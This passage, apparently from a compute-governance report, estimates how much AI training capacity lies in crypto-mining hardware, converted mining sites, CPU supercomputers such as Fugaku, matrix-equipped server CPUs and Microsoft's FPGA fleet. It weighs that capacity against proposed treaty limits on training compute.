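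The estimate also depends on how much consumer hardware exists. If advanced AI caused an economic boom, factories might make so many devices that one government could collect enough without attracting attention. *AI 2040* therefore recommends action if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could cap the total and let manufacturers trade permits, or require that new consumer chips be unable to train AI. Astral Codex Ten predicts that consumer hardware would reach that level in the mid-2030s without such a boom.

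## Cryptocurrency mining hardware and sites

Cryptocurrency miners own enormous amounts of computing hardware, but whether a state could use it for AI training depends on the type. Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine. Ethereum miners mostly used gaming graphics cards until September 2022, when the currency stopped needing miners. Mining companies also own buildings with very large power connections, and many have been renting these to AI companies since 2024.

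### Why Bitcoin chips cannot train a model

A Bitcoin miner gathers new transactions, summarizes them in a short header and runs the header through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any data into a seemingly random number. The miner wins a reward if the number is small enough, which in 2019 meant that it had to start with 18 zeros, according to *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer* (2019). Almost every attempt fails, so the miner changes the header slightly and tries again, trillions of times a second.

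Bitcoin mining chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which contain many copies of one hashing circuit. *Bitcoin ASIC vs GPU for AI Compute* (2026), published by D-Central, a company in the mining business, says that these circuits shift, combine and add whole numbers, and that the chips have no floating-point circuits. The manufacturer fixes the order of these operations in the wiring, so the owner cannot reprogram the chips to do multiplication, even though it could in principle be built from the same operations. The chips also have nowhere to store a model's parameters.

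Bitcoin mining chips are useless even for tasks that closely resemble mining. Solar Designer (2018), in *GekkoScience NEWPAC*, wrote that a small Bitcoin miner could not help crack passwords protected by SHA-256. The miner's chip hashes only block headers, always twice, and checks whether the result is below a target instead of whether it matches a password's hash.

The number of chips therefore makes no difference. Core Scientific, one of the largest American mining companies, had about 151,400 Bitcoin miners running at the end of 2025, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*), and their training capacity is zero H100e. The company has ordered mining chips made on a 3-nanometer process, which is more advanced than the H100's, but this only makes them hash more efficiently. Each machine also has a control board with a small ordinary processor and, by D-Central's figures, 256 to 512 megabytes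 of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the board could train a model with at most 32 million parameters, and very slowly.

### How many GPUs mined Ethereum

Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine at home, so they chose a hash function that was hard to speed up with specialized chips (ASICs). Each guess required reading from a file of several gigabytes, which suited graphics cards with large, fast memory. Companies eventually built Ethereum ASICs, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that these were not much more efficient than GPUs until shortly before mining ended. On September 15, 2022, in a change known as the Merge, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who put up a deposit instead of doing calculations.

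Nobody registered the cards, but one can estimate their number from the network's hash rate, the total guesses per second. Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* puts the 2022 peak at about 1,000 trillion. For the speed of a typical card, McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, collected more than 500 benchmarks. The median card drew 109 watts while mining, and typical hardware in 2022 managed 0.48 million guesses per second per watt, which together give about 52 million guesses per second. The fleet was then

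1,000 × 10¹² / (52 × 10⁶) ≈ 19 million cards.

The typical speed may be an overestimate, because people tend to benchmark new cards. McDonald also found that miners who had named their machines after the cards inside averaged only 0.38 million guesses per second per watt. If those cards drew the same power, the fleet had 24 million cards. ASICs lower the estimate, but their share is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* also gives about 20 million cards, or 9.5 million if every card had been an RTX 3080, one of the fastest available.

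Converting the fleet to H100e is harder, because mining speed depended mainly on memory bandwidth. An AMD RX 590 from 2018 mined at almost 30% of the speed of an RTX 3080, according to the figures in *Green NFTs* (2022), but it has no tensor cores and does only 12% as many 16-bit FLOP/s. Old cards could therefore stay profitable for mining long after they had become impractical for training.

| If the whole fleet consisted of | Guesses per second per card (million) | Cards (million) | 16-bit peak per card (trillion FLOP/s) | H100e |
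|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 590 | 27 | 37 | 7 | 260,000 |
| Median cards | 52 | 19 | 20 (assumed) | 390,000 |
| RTX 3080 | 95 | 10.6 | 60 | 640,000 |

The middle row assumes that about a third of the cards had tensor cores and the rest performed like the RX 590. This roughly fits McDonald's November 2021 snapshot from a popular mining program, in which AMD made 45% of the GPUs and a third of those were RX 580s, which are closely related to the RX 590. In theory, Ethereum's miners therefore owned enough hardware for six to 16 reference runs a year.

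### What the fleet could do in practice

Mining needs very little communication because each card tests guesses independently and only occasionally sends back a result. Miners therefore typically put six cards in a cheap computer, called a rig, and connected each card by a single PCIe lane. That lane carries about 2 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, compared with 64 for an RTX 4090 in a full-size slot.

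Limited memory makes this worse. Cards with too little memory for Ethereum's file had dropped out by 2022, but many of those left had only 8 gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters would fill 200 of them. If the model has 80 layers, each layer takes 20 gigabytes, so at least three RTX 3080s, with 10 gigabytes each, would have to share it. For each token, they would need about 42 microseconds to calculate at peak speed and 110 microseconds to swap partial results over their single lanes. If they cannot do both at once, utilization cannot exceed 28%, before any other losses. The links matter less for the RX 590, but only because its calculations take more than eight times as long. An owner could move the cards to better motherboards, but would have to buy these for every rig.

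Age has probably reduced the fleet more than anything else. Miners bought about 14.2 million cards between late 2020 and early 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. If those cards last five years on average, as assumed earlier for data-center chips, about 40% would still work in late 2026, and very few older cards would. That would leave around six million cards, or 150,000 H100e. Mining ran the cards continuously, which wears out fans, but McDonald found that they drew only about 74% of their rated power, so they may have aged more slowly than people assume. If they last nine years on average, nearly all the cards from the boom would still work.

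If one owner had all six million cards and ran them at 20% utilization, they could complete almost two reference runs a year. A single run would take about 3.2 million cards in more than half a million rigs, and the cards alone would draw at least 470 megawatts, compared with 28 megawatts for 40,000 H100s. Nobody could assemble that many rigs discreetly, and even a few can attract attention. *Meet “Captain Keel”* (Tully, 2026) profiles Ben Gagnon, a mining executive who once ran an Ethereum mine in the home of his girlfriend's parents in Taipei. The mine used ten times as much electricity as a typical home there, and the police, who suspected a marijuana farm, came about once a week.

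A single company's mining GPUs could have exceeded one of the stricter treaty limits. In 2021 the mining company Hut 8 spent $30 million on GPUs that together made 1.6 trillion guesses per second. McDonald estimates that this was 20,000 to 60,000 cards. Scaling down the estimate for the whole fleet gives about 620 H100e for these cards. Even at 20% utilization, they could have done almost 4e24 FLOP in a year, about four times the limit of Scher and colleagues.

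### Where the cards went

Most cards had lost their income by the next day. Some miners switched to other currencies, where the sudden competition wiped out most of the profit. Tom's Hardware reported that the hash rate of Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with a nearly identical hash function, had doubled to 158 trillion guesses per second. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* put the rise at up to 280%. A new offshoot, EthereumPoW, had a hash rate of 80 to 90 trillion, according to the mining pool F2Pool (2022). On these figures, the two absorbed between a fifth and a third of Ethereum's former hash rate, and part of that came from ASICs. An executive at Luxor, another pool, told The Block that as many as 20 to 30% of miners had shut down. Even the newest cards were losing money on Ethereum Classic at electricity prices below three cents per kilowatt-hour.

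Nobody seems to have counted where the cards went after that. Many presumably went to gamers, the obvious buyers of second-hand cards. Nvidia had also sold $526 million worth of GPUs made specifically for mining, which have no video outputs and so are of little use to gamers. McDonald equates these to 28 trillion guesses per second, less than 3% of the peak. DSHR's Blog (2022) argues that most of the electricity went to Bitcoin mining, which would mean that companies kept their power connections and replaced the machines.

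The earlier estimate of gaming cards already includes the former mining cards that still work. They differ from other gaming cards mainly in that they were once held in large groups. A state could have bought such a group much more easily in September 2022 than it could today.

### Mines that became AI data centers

Since 2024, mining companies have found that their power connections are worth more than their machines. Gagnon now runs the former Bitcoin miner Bitfarms, renamed Keel Infrastructure in April 2026. According to Tully, he planned to demolish the mines, sell the chips and construct new buildings on the same sites. CoreWeave, now the industry's best-known tenant, rents out AI computing power. It started as a crypto miner in 2016 and switched to AI in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, analysts expected AI and similar work to bring in about 70% of that year's revenue at three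 large miners, IREN, Core Scientific and TeraWulf (Ansari, 2026).

Core Scientific's conversions for CoreWeave are the best documented, because Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and company statements. The table combines three Epoch AI sources: *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) and an entry for a building in Dalton, Georgia.

| Site | Start | Finished | Power for computers (MW) | H100e | Estimated cost | Cost per MW |
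|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | November 2024 | July 2026 | 262 | 253,000 | $9.9 billion | $38 million |
| Marble, North Carolina | second half of 2024 | May 2026 | 65 | 79,000 | $2.5 billion | $38 million |
| Dalton 1, Georgia | May 2025 | by February 2026 | 28 | 32,000 | $1.1 billion | $39 million |

The costs per megawatt, which include the chips, are similar, presumably because Epoch AI estimates them from capacity. The landlord pays a much smaller part. CleanSpark, another Bitcoin miner, expects to spend $10 to 12 million per megawatt on a 175-megawatt site in Georgia, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CleanSpark secures USD 6.6 billion AI data center lease*. If that is typical, the tenant's chips, servers and other equipment account for about 70% of the total.

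Very little of the mine itself is worth keeping. The mining machines are removed, along with their power supplies, which according to D-Central are built to feed hashing boards at a fixed 12 volts. Cooling is a larger job. According to Core Scientific's report, a traditional data-center rack draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while an AI rack draws 50 or more and increasingly over 100, which usually requires liquid cooling. A mine also needs hardly any internal network, whereas a training cluster needs fast links between all its servers. Backup power often has to be added too, because an unplanned outage stops a training run, while a miner can switch off when electricity is scarce and lose only some income. In August 2025, satellite images showed the Dalton building with most of its roof but no cooling units or generators yet.

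Core Scientific's ten sites have grid connections for 1.4 gigawatts but can offer customers only about 920 megawatts, presumably because cooling and reserves use the rest. Transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive. Denton took 20 months, about as long as the 18 to 24 months the company gives for a conventional new data center. But that range excludes the wait for a grid connection, which a mine already has.

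Hut 8 hopes to finish sooner. On December 1, 2026, it leased out about 200 megawatts of already connected power, with completion due in the second quarter of 2027, according to Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*. Such dates deserve some skepticism. *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026), by VanEck, an investment firm with a stake in the sector, found in June that miners had delivered only about a quarter of the AI capacity they had leased out.

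The finished site at Denton alone has the computing power for six reference runs a year, but all of it comes from new Nvidia B200s, which a treaty would track from the factory. With chips like these, the reference run needs about 41 megawatts. A state without access to them could fill a mine with other hardware, such as RTX 4090s. The reference run would take 240,000 of these cards, drawing 108 megawatts, and four of Core Scientific's ten sites have connections of 150 megawatts or more. The state would still have to get the cards elsewhere, because Bitcoin mining machines don't contain them.

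## CPUs: Fugaku-LLM and ordinary servers

The easiest computers to buy in bulk are ordinary servers, which run websites, databases and office software on CPUs. Most CPUs are very slow at training. But Japanese researchers have trained a language model on CPUs alone, and since 2023 Intel has sold server CPUs with built-in circuits for matrix multiplication.

### Why CPUs are slow and what has changed

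Much of a CPU core's circuitry helps it run a varied sequence of instructions quickly, for example by guessing which instruction will come next. This suits a database, but training mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. GPUs use more of the chip for arithmetic.

Vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, have narrowed the gap between CPUs and GPUs. A 512-bit vector unit holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, so a core with two such units can do 32 multiplications and 32 additions per clock cycle, or 64 operations. A CPU with 40 of these cores at 2 GHz does about 5 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, while an H100 does 990 trillion at 16 bits.

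Matrix units narrow the gap much further. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes Intel's version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Each core has eight small stores called tiles, each holding up to 16 rows of 32 BF16 numbers. One instruction multiplies two tiles and adds the products to 32-bit totals in a third, which takes 16,384 operations (16 × 16 × 32 multiplications and as many additions). Intel (2022) reports 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle, compared with 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers in the previous generation.

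Matrix units are also spreading beyond servers. Arm, whose designs many chipmakers use, has a counterpart called SME. *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (2025) describes software that reached up to 94% of the peak speed measured on an Apple M4 Pro, a personal computer chip.

Memory bandwidth is the other traditional weakness of CPUs. A 2023 Intel server CPU with eight memory channels can read about 307 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of what an H100 can. This is a serious handicap for running a finished model, which requires reading every parameter again for each new token, but it matters less in training, as with the Sunway processor. A CPU server can also hold several terabytes of memory, so a model with 100 billion parameters, which would fill the memory of 20 H100s, could fit in one server.

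### How the Fugaku team trained its model

Fugaku, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, led the TOP500 from June 2020 to November 2021. It has 158,976 nodes, each with one Fujitsu A64FX, a 48-core CPU with wide vector units but no matrix units. Each A64FX has 32 gigabytes of fast memory that supplies 1,024 gigabytes per second, which is plenty for a chip that does at most 13.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s.

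In May 2023, RIKEN, Fujitsu, Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) and Tohoku University began a government-backed project to train language models on the machine. Nagoya University and two companies, CyberAgent and Kotoba Technologies, joined in August. In May 2024 they released Fugaku-LLM, with 13 billion parameters. According to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), they trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese, using 13,824 nodes. By the usual formula, this took

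6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 380 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.0e22 FLOP.

The reference run is almost 17,000 times larger. Fugaku-LLM still used three times the compute at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

Much of the project went into speeding up the software. Shirahata (2025), one of the project's leaders at Fujitsu, says in the talk *Fugaku-LLM* that training initially reached only 10% of the machine's 32-bit peak. Fujitsu had already adapted a standard library of neural-network routines to the A64FX, but nobody had prepared Fugaku for large language models. The team converted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training program written for GPUs, and rewrote the matrix routines it relies on.

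For some calculations, PyTorch assigned each matrix multiplication to a single core. Training Fugaku-LLM often required only six of these at a time, so 42 of the 48 cores were idle. The team rewrote the routine so that groups of cores shared each multiplication, which improved overall training performance by 25%.

In tests, the team spread each copy of the 13-billion-parameter model over 48 nodes, which spent about 90% of their time exchanging data or waiting for it. The team tripled communication speed, partly by arranging the work so that nodes exchanged data with their physical neighbors. Shirahata also reports that the converted program and faster matrix routines gave a sixfold speedup, from 110 seconds to 18.

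These speedups apply to particular parts or tests, so they cannot be multiplied together to give an 18-fold gain. For a model with 30 billion parameters, efficiency rose from 10% to about 20% of the 32-bit peak, well short of the 50% target.

The final run was probably even less efficient. Shirahata says pretraining took about two months. If the nodes worked throughout, each averaged 0.41 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 6% of its 32-bit peak and 3% of its 16-bit peak. At 20% of the 32-bit peak, the same work would have taken about 18 days. The two months may include interruptions and restarts. The 13-billion-parameter model also has smaller matrices than the one in the efficiency test, which makes it harder to keep the cores busy.

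Fugaku-LLM worked, averaging 5.5 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and scoring 9.18 in the humanities and social sciences category. Tokyo Tech called this the best result among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data. That was a fairly small group in 2024, since many Japanese developers started from foreign models and trained them further.

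### What all of Fugaku could train

Training Fugaku-LLM used 8.7% of Fugaku. At 13.5 trillion FLOP/s per CPU, the machine's 158,976 CPUs equal about 2,200 H100e. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021) gives 12.3 trillion FLOP/s per CPU at the slightly lower normal clock rate, which would make the total about 2,000 H100e.

| Speed assumed for all of Fugaku | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 1e24 FLOP | Time for the reference run |
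|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM's average | 2.1e24 | 6 months | 240 years |
| 20% of the 32-bit peak | 6.8e24 | 54 days | 74 years |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 2.7e25 | 14 days | 18 years |

The last row is probably unachievable, because it would require about four times the best efficiency reported in the talk. The first two rows assume that the team could use the whole machine as efficiently as part of it.

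The project's own early estimate was similar. Tokyo Tech's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」政策対応枠における大規模言語モデル分散並列学習手法の開発について* (2023), a set of slides for the education ministry, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 3e25 FLOP. That would occupy all of Fugaku for more than three and a half years at 25% efficiency, which the team said it had reached by September 2023. The slides list the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, a figure that includes the speedup from skipping zeros. Without that speedup, an H100 is about 73 times as fast as an A64FX, half the ratio the slides suggest.

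The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) was more optimistic. It suggested that all of Fugaku might train a model with 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens, because the machine has 11.5 times as many nodes as the project used. But multiplying both parameters and tokens by 11.5 requires about 130 times as much compute. At the same efficiency, the run would take almost two years instead of two months.

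Fugaku could therefore break the strictest proposed limit on training, 1e24 FLOP, but would be a very poor choice for anything much larger. It draws about 30 megawatts, while the chips in an equivalent H100 cluster would draw 1.5 megawatts. Fugaku is a weak guide to newer CPU-only machines, because the processors in China's LineShine have matrix units and are about 18 times as fast as Fugaku's A64FX in 16-bit arithmetic.

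### The speed of a server CPU with a matrix unit

A chip's peak speed is its number of cores multiplied by operations per cycle and clock rate. For Intel's Xeon 8480+, a 56-core server CPU from the first generation with AMX, running at 2 GHz, this gives

56 × 1,024 × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 115 trillion FLOP/s,

or 0.12 H100e. That is slightly less than a V100 and more than 20 times as much as the 40-core CPU without a matrix unit. Phoronix's *Intel Xeon 6980P "Granite Rapids" Linux Benchmarks* lists 128 cores for a newer model, with a base clock of 2.0 GHz and a maximum of 3.2 GHz with all cores active. Its peak is therefore between 262 and 419 trillion FLOP/s. The lower figure is safer, because chips usually slow down during months of heavy matrix work.

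In practice, these CPUs reach a much smaller share of their peak speed than GPUs do. *DualPace* (2026), a paper on running language models across GPUs and CPUs, cites measurements of 20 trillion FLOP/s for the first AMX generation and 40 trillion for the newer one. That would be 17% and 15% of peak for the two chips above, though the tests may have used CPUs with fewer cores.

*Harnessing Deep Learning and HPC Kernels via High-Level Loop and Tensor Abstractions* (2023) reports that a chain of neural-network layers reached at most 37.4% of peak speed on the 56-core Xeon. This was because each layer's results had to move between cores through a shared cache (fast memory on the chip), which could not keep up with the matrix units. Two CPUs without AMX, a 64-core Amazon Graviton 3 and a 16-core AMD desktop chip, reached over 90% of their peaks in the same test, but the Xeon was still up to 3.3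 times as fast as the Amazon chip and 6.6 times as fast as AMD's.

Newer CPUs also used a smaller share of their peak speed, even before CPUs had matrix units. *Etalumis* (2019), a project that used neural networks to analyze physics simulations, measured training on five generations of Intel CPUs. The oldest reached 43% of its peak and the two newest reached 20 to 22%, although the newest trained more than three times as fast. Better software can recover some of the loss. In *Tensor Processing Primitives* (2021), the matrix calculations in further training of BERT, an early language model, ran at 66 to 84% of peak on several CPUs. Those calculations took three-quarters to nine-tenths of the total time, so the whole job must have been somewhat less efficient.

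All these Xeon, Graviton and AMD measurements come from single chips or servers. Nobody appears to have trained a large language model from scratch on thousands of AMX servers, and Fugaku-LLM suggests that efficiency could fall a lot at that scale. Twenty trillion FLOP/s per CPU is therefore a reasonable guess for the 56-core chip but could easily be too high for a large run.

### How many servers would match the reference run

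The reference run needs 15.9 exaflop/s of useful work to finish in a year. That takes about 790,000 of the 56-core CPUs at 20 trillion FLOP/s each, or 400,000 two-CPU servers. If the CPUs could sustain the 37.4% measured for the layers, about 185,000 servers would be enough. At the measured speed of the newer generation, the run would take 200,000 servers.

Many server CPUs have fewer cores than this. *DualPace*, for example, used a 12-core Xeon with AMX. If the average matrix-equipped CPU has 28 cores, the reference run needs 800,000 servers instead of 400,000.

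If manufacturers ship 12 million servers a year and a third of them have matrix units, the reference run would need between a tenth and a fifth of one year's supply of matrix-equipped servers. The shipment figure is a rough assumption, but there would be enough servers even if the true number were half that.

A very large cloud company might already own enough servers. The table is for a hypothetical company with four million servers, a quarter of which have CPUs with matrix units. Those CPUs have 28 cores each. The older CPUs, which lack matrix units, have 20 cores each and run at 40% of their 32-bit peak.

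| Part of the fleet | Servers | CPUs | Useful speed per CPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Reference runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With matrix units | 1 million | 2 million | 10 | 1.3 |
| Without matrix units | 3 million | 6 million | 1 | 0.4 |

A quarter of the servers would provide about three-quarters of the training capacity. A fleet's capacity could therefore grow several times over as companies replace old servers with new ones, without adding machines.

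A state seems unlikely to use that capacity for the reference run, because it would have to take most of the newer servers away from paying customers for a year or buy hundreds of thousands more. The CPUs in 400,000 large servers would draw almost 280 megawatts, ten times as much as the equivalent H100s. Spare capacity at quiet times would not help much, because the machines in a training run have to stay synchronized.

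A smaller run of 1e24 FLOP would take only 800 of the larger servers for a year, or 1,600 of the average ones. That is less than 0.2% of the matrix-equipped servers in the assumed fleet. A cloud company could set aside this many without customers noticing, and their CPUs would draw less than a megawatt.

### Work that suits CPUs better

CPUs already do much of the work around a training run. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a comparison of ways to split text into tokens, used a single AMD server CPU to convert a dataset into 72 billion tokens in three hours. Training a model on those tokens then took the equivalent of 68 hours on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. At the same speed, one CPU could convert the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus in 26 days. At the University of Bonn, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build language models for Portuguese, likewise processed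 its data on Intel CPUs and trained on A100s.

Reinforcement learning gives CPUs a larger role. When a model is trained to program, CPUs have to run each program it writes and check whether the tests pass. Other tasks may need a web browser or a simulated office system. A developer can run thousands of these software environments at once on ordinary servers because they hardly need to communicate with one another. Counts of training compute usually leave this work out, since it involves running ordinary software rather than the model.

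CPUs can also generate some of the practice attempts. In the *DualPace* measurements, a 12-core Xeon was up to almost 100 times slower than an RTX 4090 at the main matrix calculations of an eight-billion-parameter model when using only its vector units, and about ten times slower when using AMX. The attempts don't depend on each other, so a state could spread them over many slow machines and save its accelerators for updating the model.

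None of this would let a state without accelerators train a frontier model, but a state with a small hidden stock of accelerators could get more out of them by using CPUs that nobody monitors.

### When inspectors could ignore CPUs

MIRI considers most CPUs too weak to monitor for now. To test this, the table compares CPUs with two of the proposed limits and the reference run. It uses the measured speeds for the AMX chips, 20% of the 32-bit peak for the A64FX and 40% for the older server CPU.

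| CPU | Useful speed (trillion FLOP/s) | CPUs for 1e24 FLOP in a year | CPUs for 1e25 FLOP | CPUs for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cores, no matrix unit | 2 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 7.9 million |
| A64FX | 1.35 | 23,000 | 230,000 | 12 million |
| 56-core Xeon with AMX | 20 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 790,000 |
| 128-core Xeon with AMX | 40 | 790 | 7,900 | 400,000 |

MIRI's view holds up well for CPUs without matrix units. Reaching even the strictest limit would take about 8,000 two-CPU servers running for a year, and probably more after communication losses. A government could find that many, but 250 A100s would do the same work with far less trouble. These CPUs can safely be ignored at 1e25 FLOP and above.

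Whether CPUs with matrix units matter depends on the treaty's compute limit. The reference run would take so many that a state able to collect them could almost certainly find better hardware. A run of 1e25 FLOP would take 4,000 to 8,000 servers, which is a large project but feasible for a cloud company or a government. A run of 1e24 FLOP would take only 400 to 800 servers, so a treaty with that limit could not ignore these chips just because they are slow.

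Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cited, a limit of 1e24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2e22 FLOP after four years to restrict the same capability. About 20 of the 56-core CPUs could do that much computation in a year.

But monitoring them all would be impractical. Scher and colleagues' limit for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100s, has the same peak speed as only 69 servers with two 56-core Xeons each, and many ordinary companies have more servers than that. Owning matrix units also doesn't show that a buyer is interested in AI, because they are built into the CPU. They are becoming useful for ordinary science too. Cui and Liu split 32-bit numbers into several BF16 parts, multiplied the parts with AMX and added up the results. For large matrices, this was faster than Intel's 32-bit routine.

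## FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips

Some cloud servers contain an FPGA as well as a CPU. The owner of an FPGA can rewire its circuits after buying it, so a chip sold for handling network traffic could in principle multiply matrices instead. Microsoft alone has installed nearly a million of them. But FPGAs are slow for their price, and nobody appears to have trained anything close to a large language model on them.

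### What flexibility costs

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits can be changed after it is made, unlike those of an ordinary chip. It consists of a grid of small logic blocks with programmable connections between them. Each block contains a lookup table, a tiny memory that lists the output for every combination of inputs. An engineer describes the desired circuit in a hardware description language, and software turns the description into a configuration file that fills the tables and sets the connections. The engineer can change the circuit by loading a different file.

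An FPGA's switches take up space that a fixed chip would use for arithmetic, and they delay every signal that passes through them. Most FPGA designs therefore run at 100 to 500 MHz, while an H100 runs at about 1,800 MHz. Manufacturers recover some of the speed by adding fixed circuits for common tasks, such as multiplying and adding.

One of the most powerful FPGA families is the Agilex 7 M-Series from Altera, which Intel wholly owned until 2025. According to Altera's *Agilex® 7 M-Series*, the largest chip has 12,300 multiplier blocks and a 16-bit peak of 38 trillion FLOP/s. If each block does two multiplications and two additions per cycle, reaching that peak takes a clock of about 770 MHz, which is faster than most complete designs run.

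| | Agilex 7 M-Series | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 38 | 990 |
| 8-bit integer peak (trillion operations per second) | 89 | 1,980 |
| Fast memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 |
| Bandwidth of that memory (gigabytes per second) | 820 | 3,350 |
| Price | about $9,500 (similar AMD card) | $40,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.038 | 1 |
| Chips for 1e24 FLOP in a year | 2,100 | 80 |
| Chips for the reference run | 1.04 million | 40,000 |

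The price is the list price of the Alveo V80, which AMD sells for similar work. At that price, an H100e of FPGAs costs about $250,000, six times as much as an H100. FPGAs compare much better on memory bandwidth, with a dollar buying about as much in FPGAs as in H100s. This matters mainly for running finished language models. In Altera's announcement of the chip, a company that uses it claims 3.5 times better performance per dollar than leading GPUs for that work.

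Intel also made an FPGA specifically for AI, the Stratix 10 NX. Intel's *Real Performance of FPGAs Tops GPUs in the Race to Accelerate AI* gives it a peak of 143 trillion FLOP/s in block floating point 16, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent. That is about a seventh of an H100's 16-bit speed and a fourteenth of its 8-bit speed. The 8-bit comparison is probably more appropriate, because the Stratix is no faster with 8-bit integers, which suggests that its multipliers handle only about 8 bits of each number.

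### Microsoft's million FPGAs

Microsoft began Project Catapult in 2010 to speed up its search engine, Bing. Microsoft Research's *Project Catapult* describes a pilot with 1,632 servers in 2012, followed by large-scale installation in 2015. Each FPGA sat on the cable between a server and the network, where it could process traffic for Microsoft's Azure cloud or help rank search results. Ranking with FPGAs raised Bing's throughput by 50%. By about 2018 Microsoft had installed "nearly a million Intel FPGAs".

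Project Brainwave used this fleet to run neural networks. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (Chung, Fowers and colleagues, 2018) explains why FPGAs suited the job. Search queries arrive one at a time, and users expect answers immediately. A GPU works best when it can reuse each parameter across a batch of queries, but collecting a batch takes time. Brainwave stored the parameters inside the FPGAs, where the circuits could read them at up to 35 terabytes per second. In one test on a Stratix 10, it reached 82% of the chip's peak speed on a single query. In Bing, it ran a model more than ten times larger than the CPUs had run and cut the response time from 9 milliseconds to 0.85.

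Training doesn't need this, because the developer has all the text in advance and can process millions of tokens together. The GPU's need for large batches is therefore no disadvantage. Chung and colleagues described GPUs as popular for training, and Brainwave served models that had already been trained.

The fleet was also much weaker than its size suggests. The table uses Chung and colleagues' peak speeds for three generations of Intel FPGAs and assumes a million chips of each at 40% utilization. The 8-bit column is for a floating-point format Microsoft designed for Brainwave.

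| FPGA | 16-bit integer peak (trillion per second) | 8-bit peak (trillion per second) | H100e per million chips, 16-bit | Reference runs per year, 16-bit | Reference runs per year, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratix V | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1,400 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Arria 10 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 1,800 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Stratix 10 | 11.5 | 90 | 11,600 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Most of the million FPGAs were probably Stratix V and Arria 10 chips, since Chung and colleagues were still testing a pre-production Stratix 10 in 2018. If so, the whole fleet had less 16-bit capacity than 2,000 H100s. It could still reach Scher and colleagues' 1e24 FLOP limit in about three weeks if the chips could work together at 40% utilization.

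Microsoft's cloud FPGAs almost certainly could not have served as AI training compute. The first production cards had 40-gigabit network links, which carry about 10 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, a ninetieth of what an H100's links carry. The FPGAs also had to keep handling their servers' network traffic, so Microsoft could not have used them for training without disrupting its cloud.

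### What replaced them

In *Think Different*, a 2024 talk, Andrew Putnam, a Microsoft engineer who worked on Catapult, rated Brainwave as competitive with GPUs but generally inferior on performance, though better once he included the full cost. He attributed FPGAs' loss of the AI market mostly to software and timing. Designs were hard to move between FPGAs because they lacked common tools, and models changed too quickly for anyone to care about clever hardware. An early Catapult experiment had run into a similar problem. The FPGA was 250 times as fast as the CPU code at scoring search results, but within months programmers had improved the CPU code enough to cut the advantage to about 30 times.

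Microsoft doesn't seem to have named a direct successor to Brainwave, but it now designs fixed chips for the same purpose. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) describes an inference accelerator that does over 5,000 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, about two and a half times as many as an H100. Microsoft also plans to shut down its rentable FPGA machines on May 31, 2027, and recommends that customers move to Nvidia GPU machines, including those with V100s and H100s. The FPGA machines use AMD's Alveo U250 card. AMD lists its peak as 33 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a sixtieth of an H100's.

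FPGAs have lasted longer in networking. *Azure SmartNIC*, a set of technical notes on Microsoft's network cards, lists several later generations. InfoQ's *Azure Boost DPU* (2024) reports that Microsoft announced its own networking and storage chip in late 2024. Many older cards may still be in use, though, since Putnam said that some servers from 2014 were still running. Chinese sellers offer others on eBay, but these don't work in a standard server, probably because they depend on Azure's own software.

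### Why training is harder than running a model

To run a model, an FPGA needs the parameters and can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. In training, the chip needs many of those results again for the backward pass, so it has to keep them. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters has 80 layers, and each layer saves 17 lists of 10,000 16-bit numbers for every token. That comes to

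80 × 17 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 27 megabytes per token.

A Stratix 10 has about 30 megabytes of on-chip memory, so the results stored for a single token would nearly fill it. The program can discard some results and recalculate them later, but this takes extra arithmetic. It can also use separate memory chips, but then the FPGA loses the fast access that made Brainwave efficient.

The backward pass needs its own circuits, some to send the error back through the layers and others to calculate the corrections to the weights. The FPGA must either have room for all these circuits at once or use general ones that suit each step less well.

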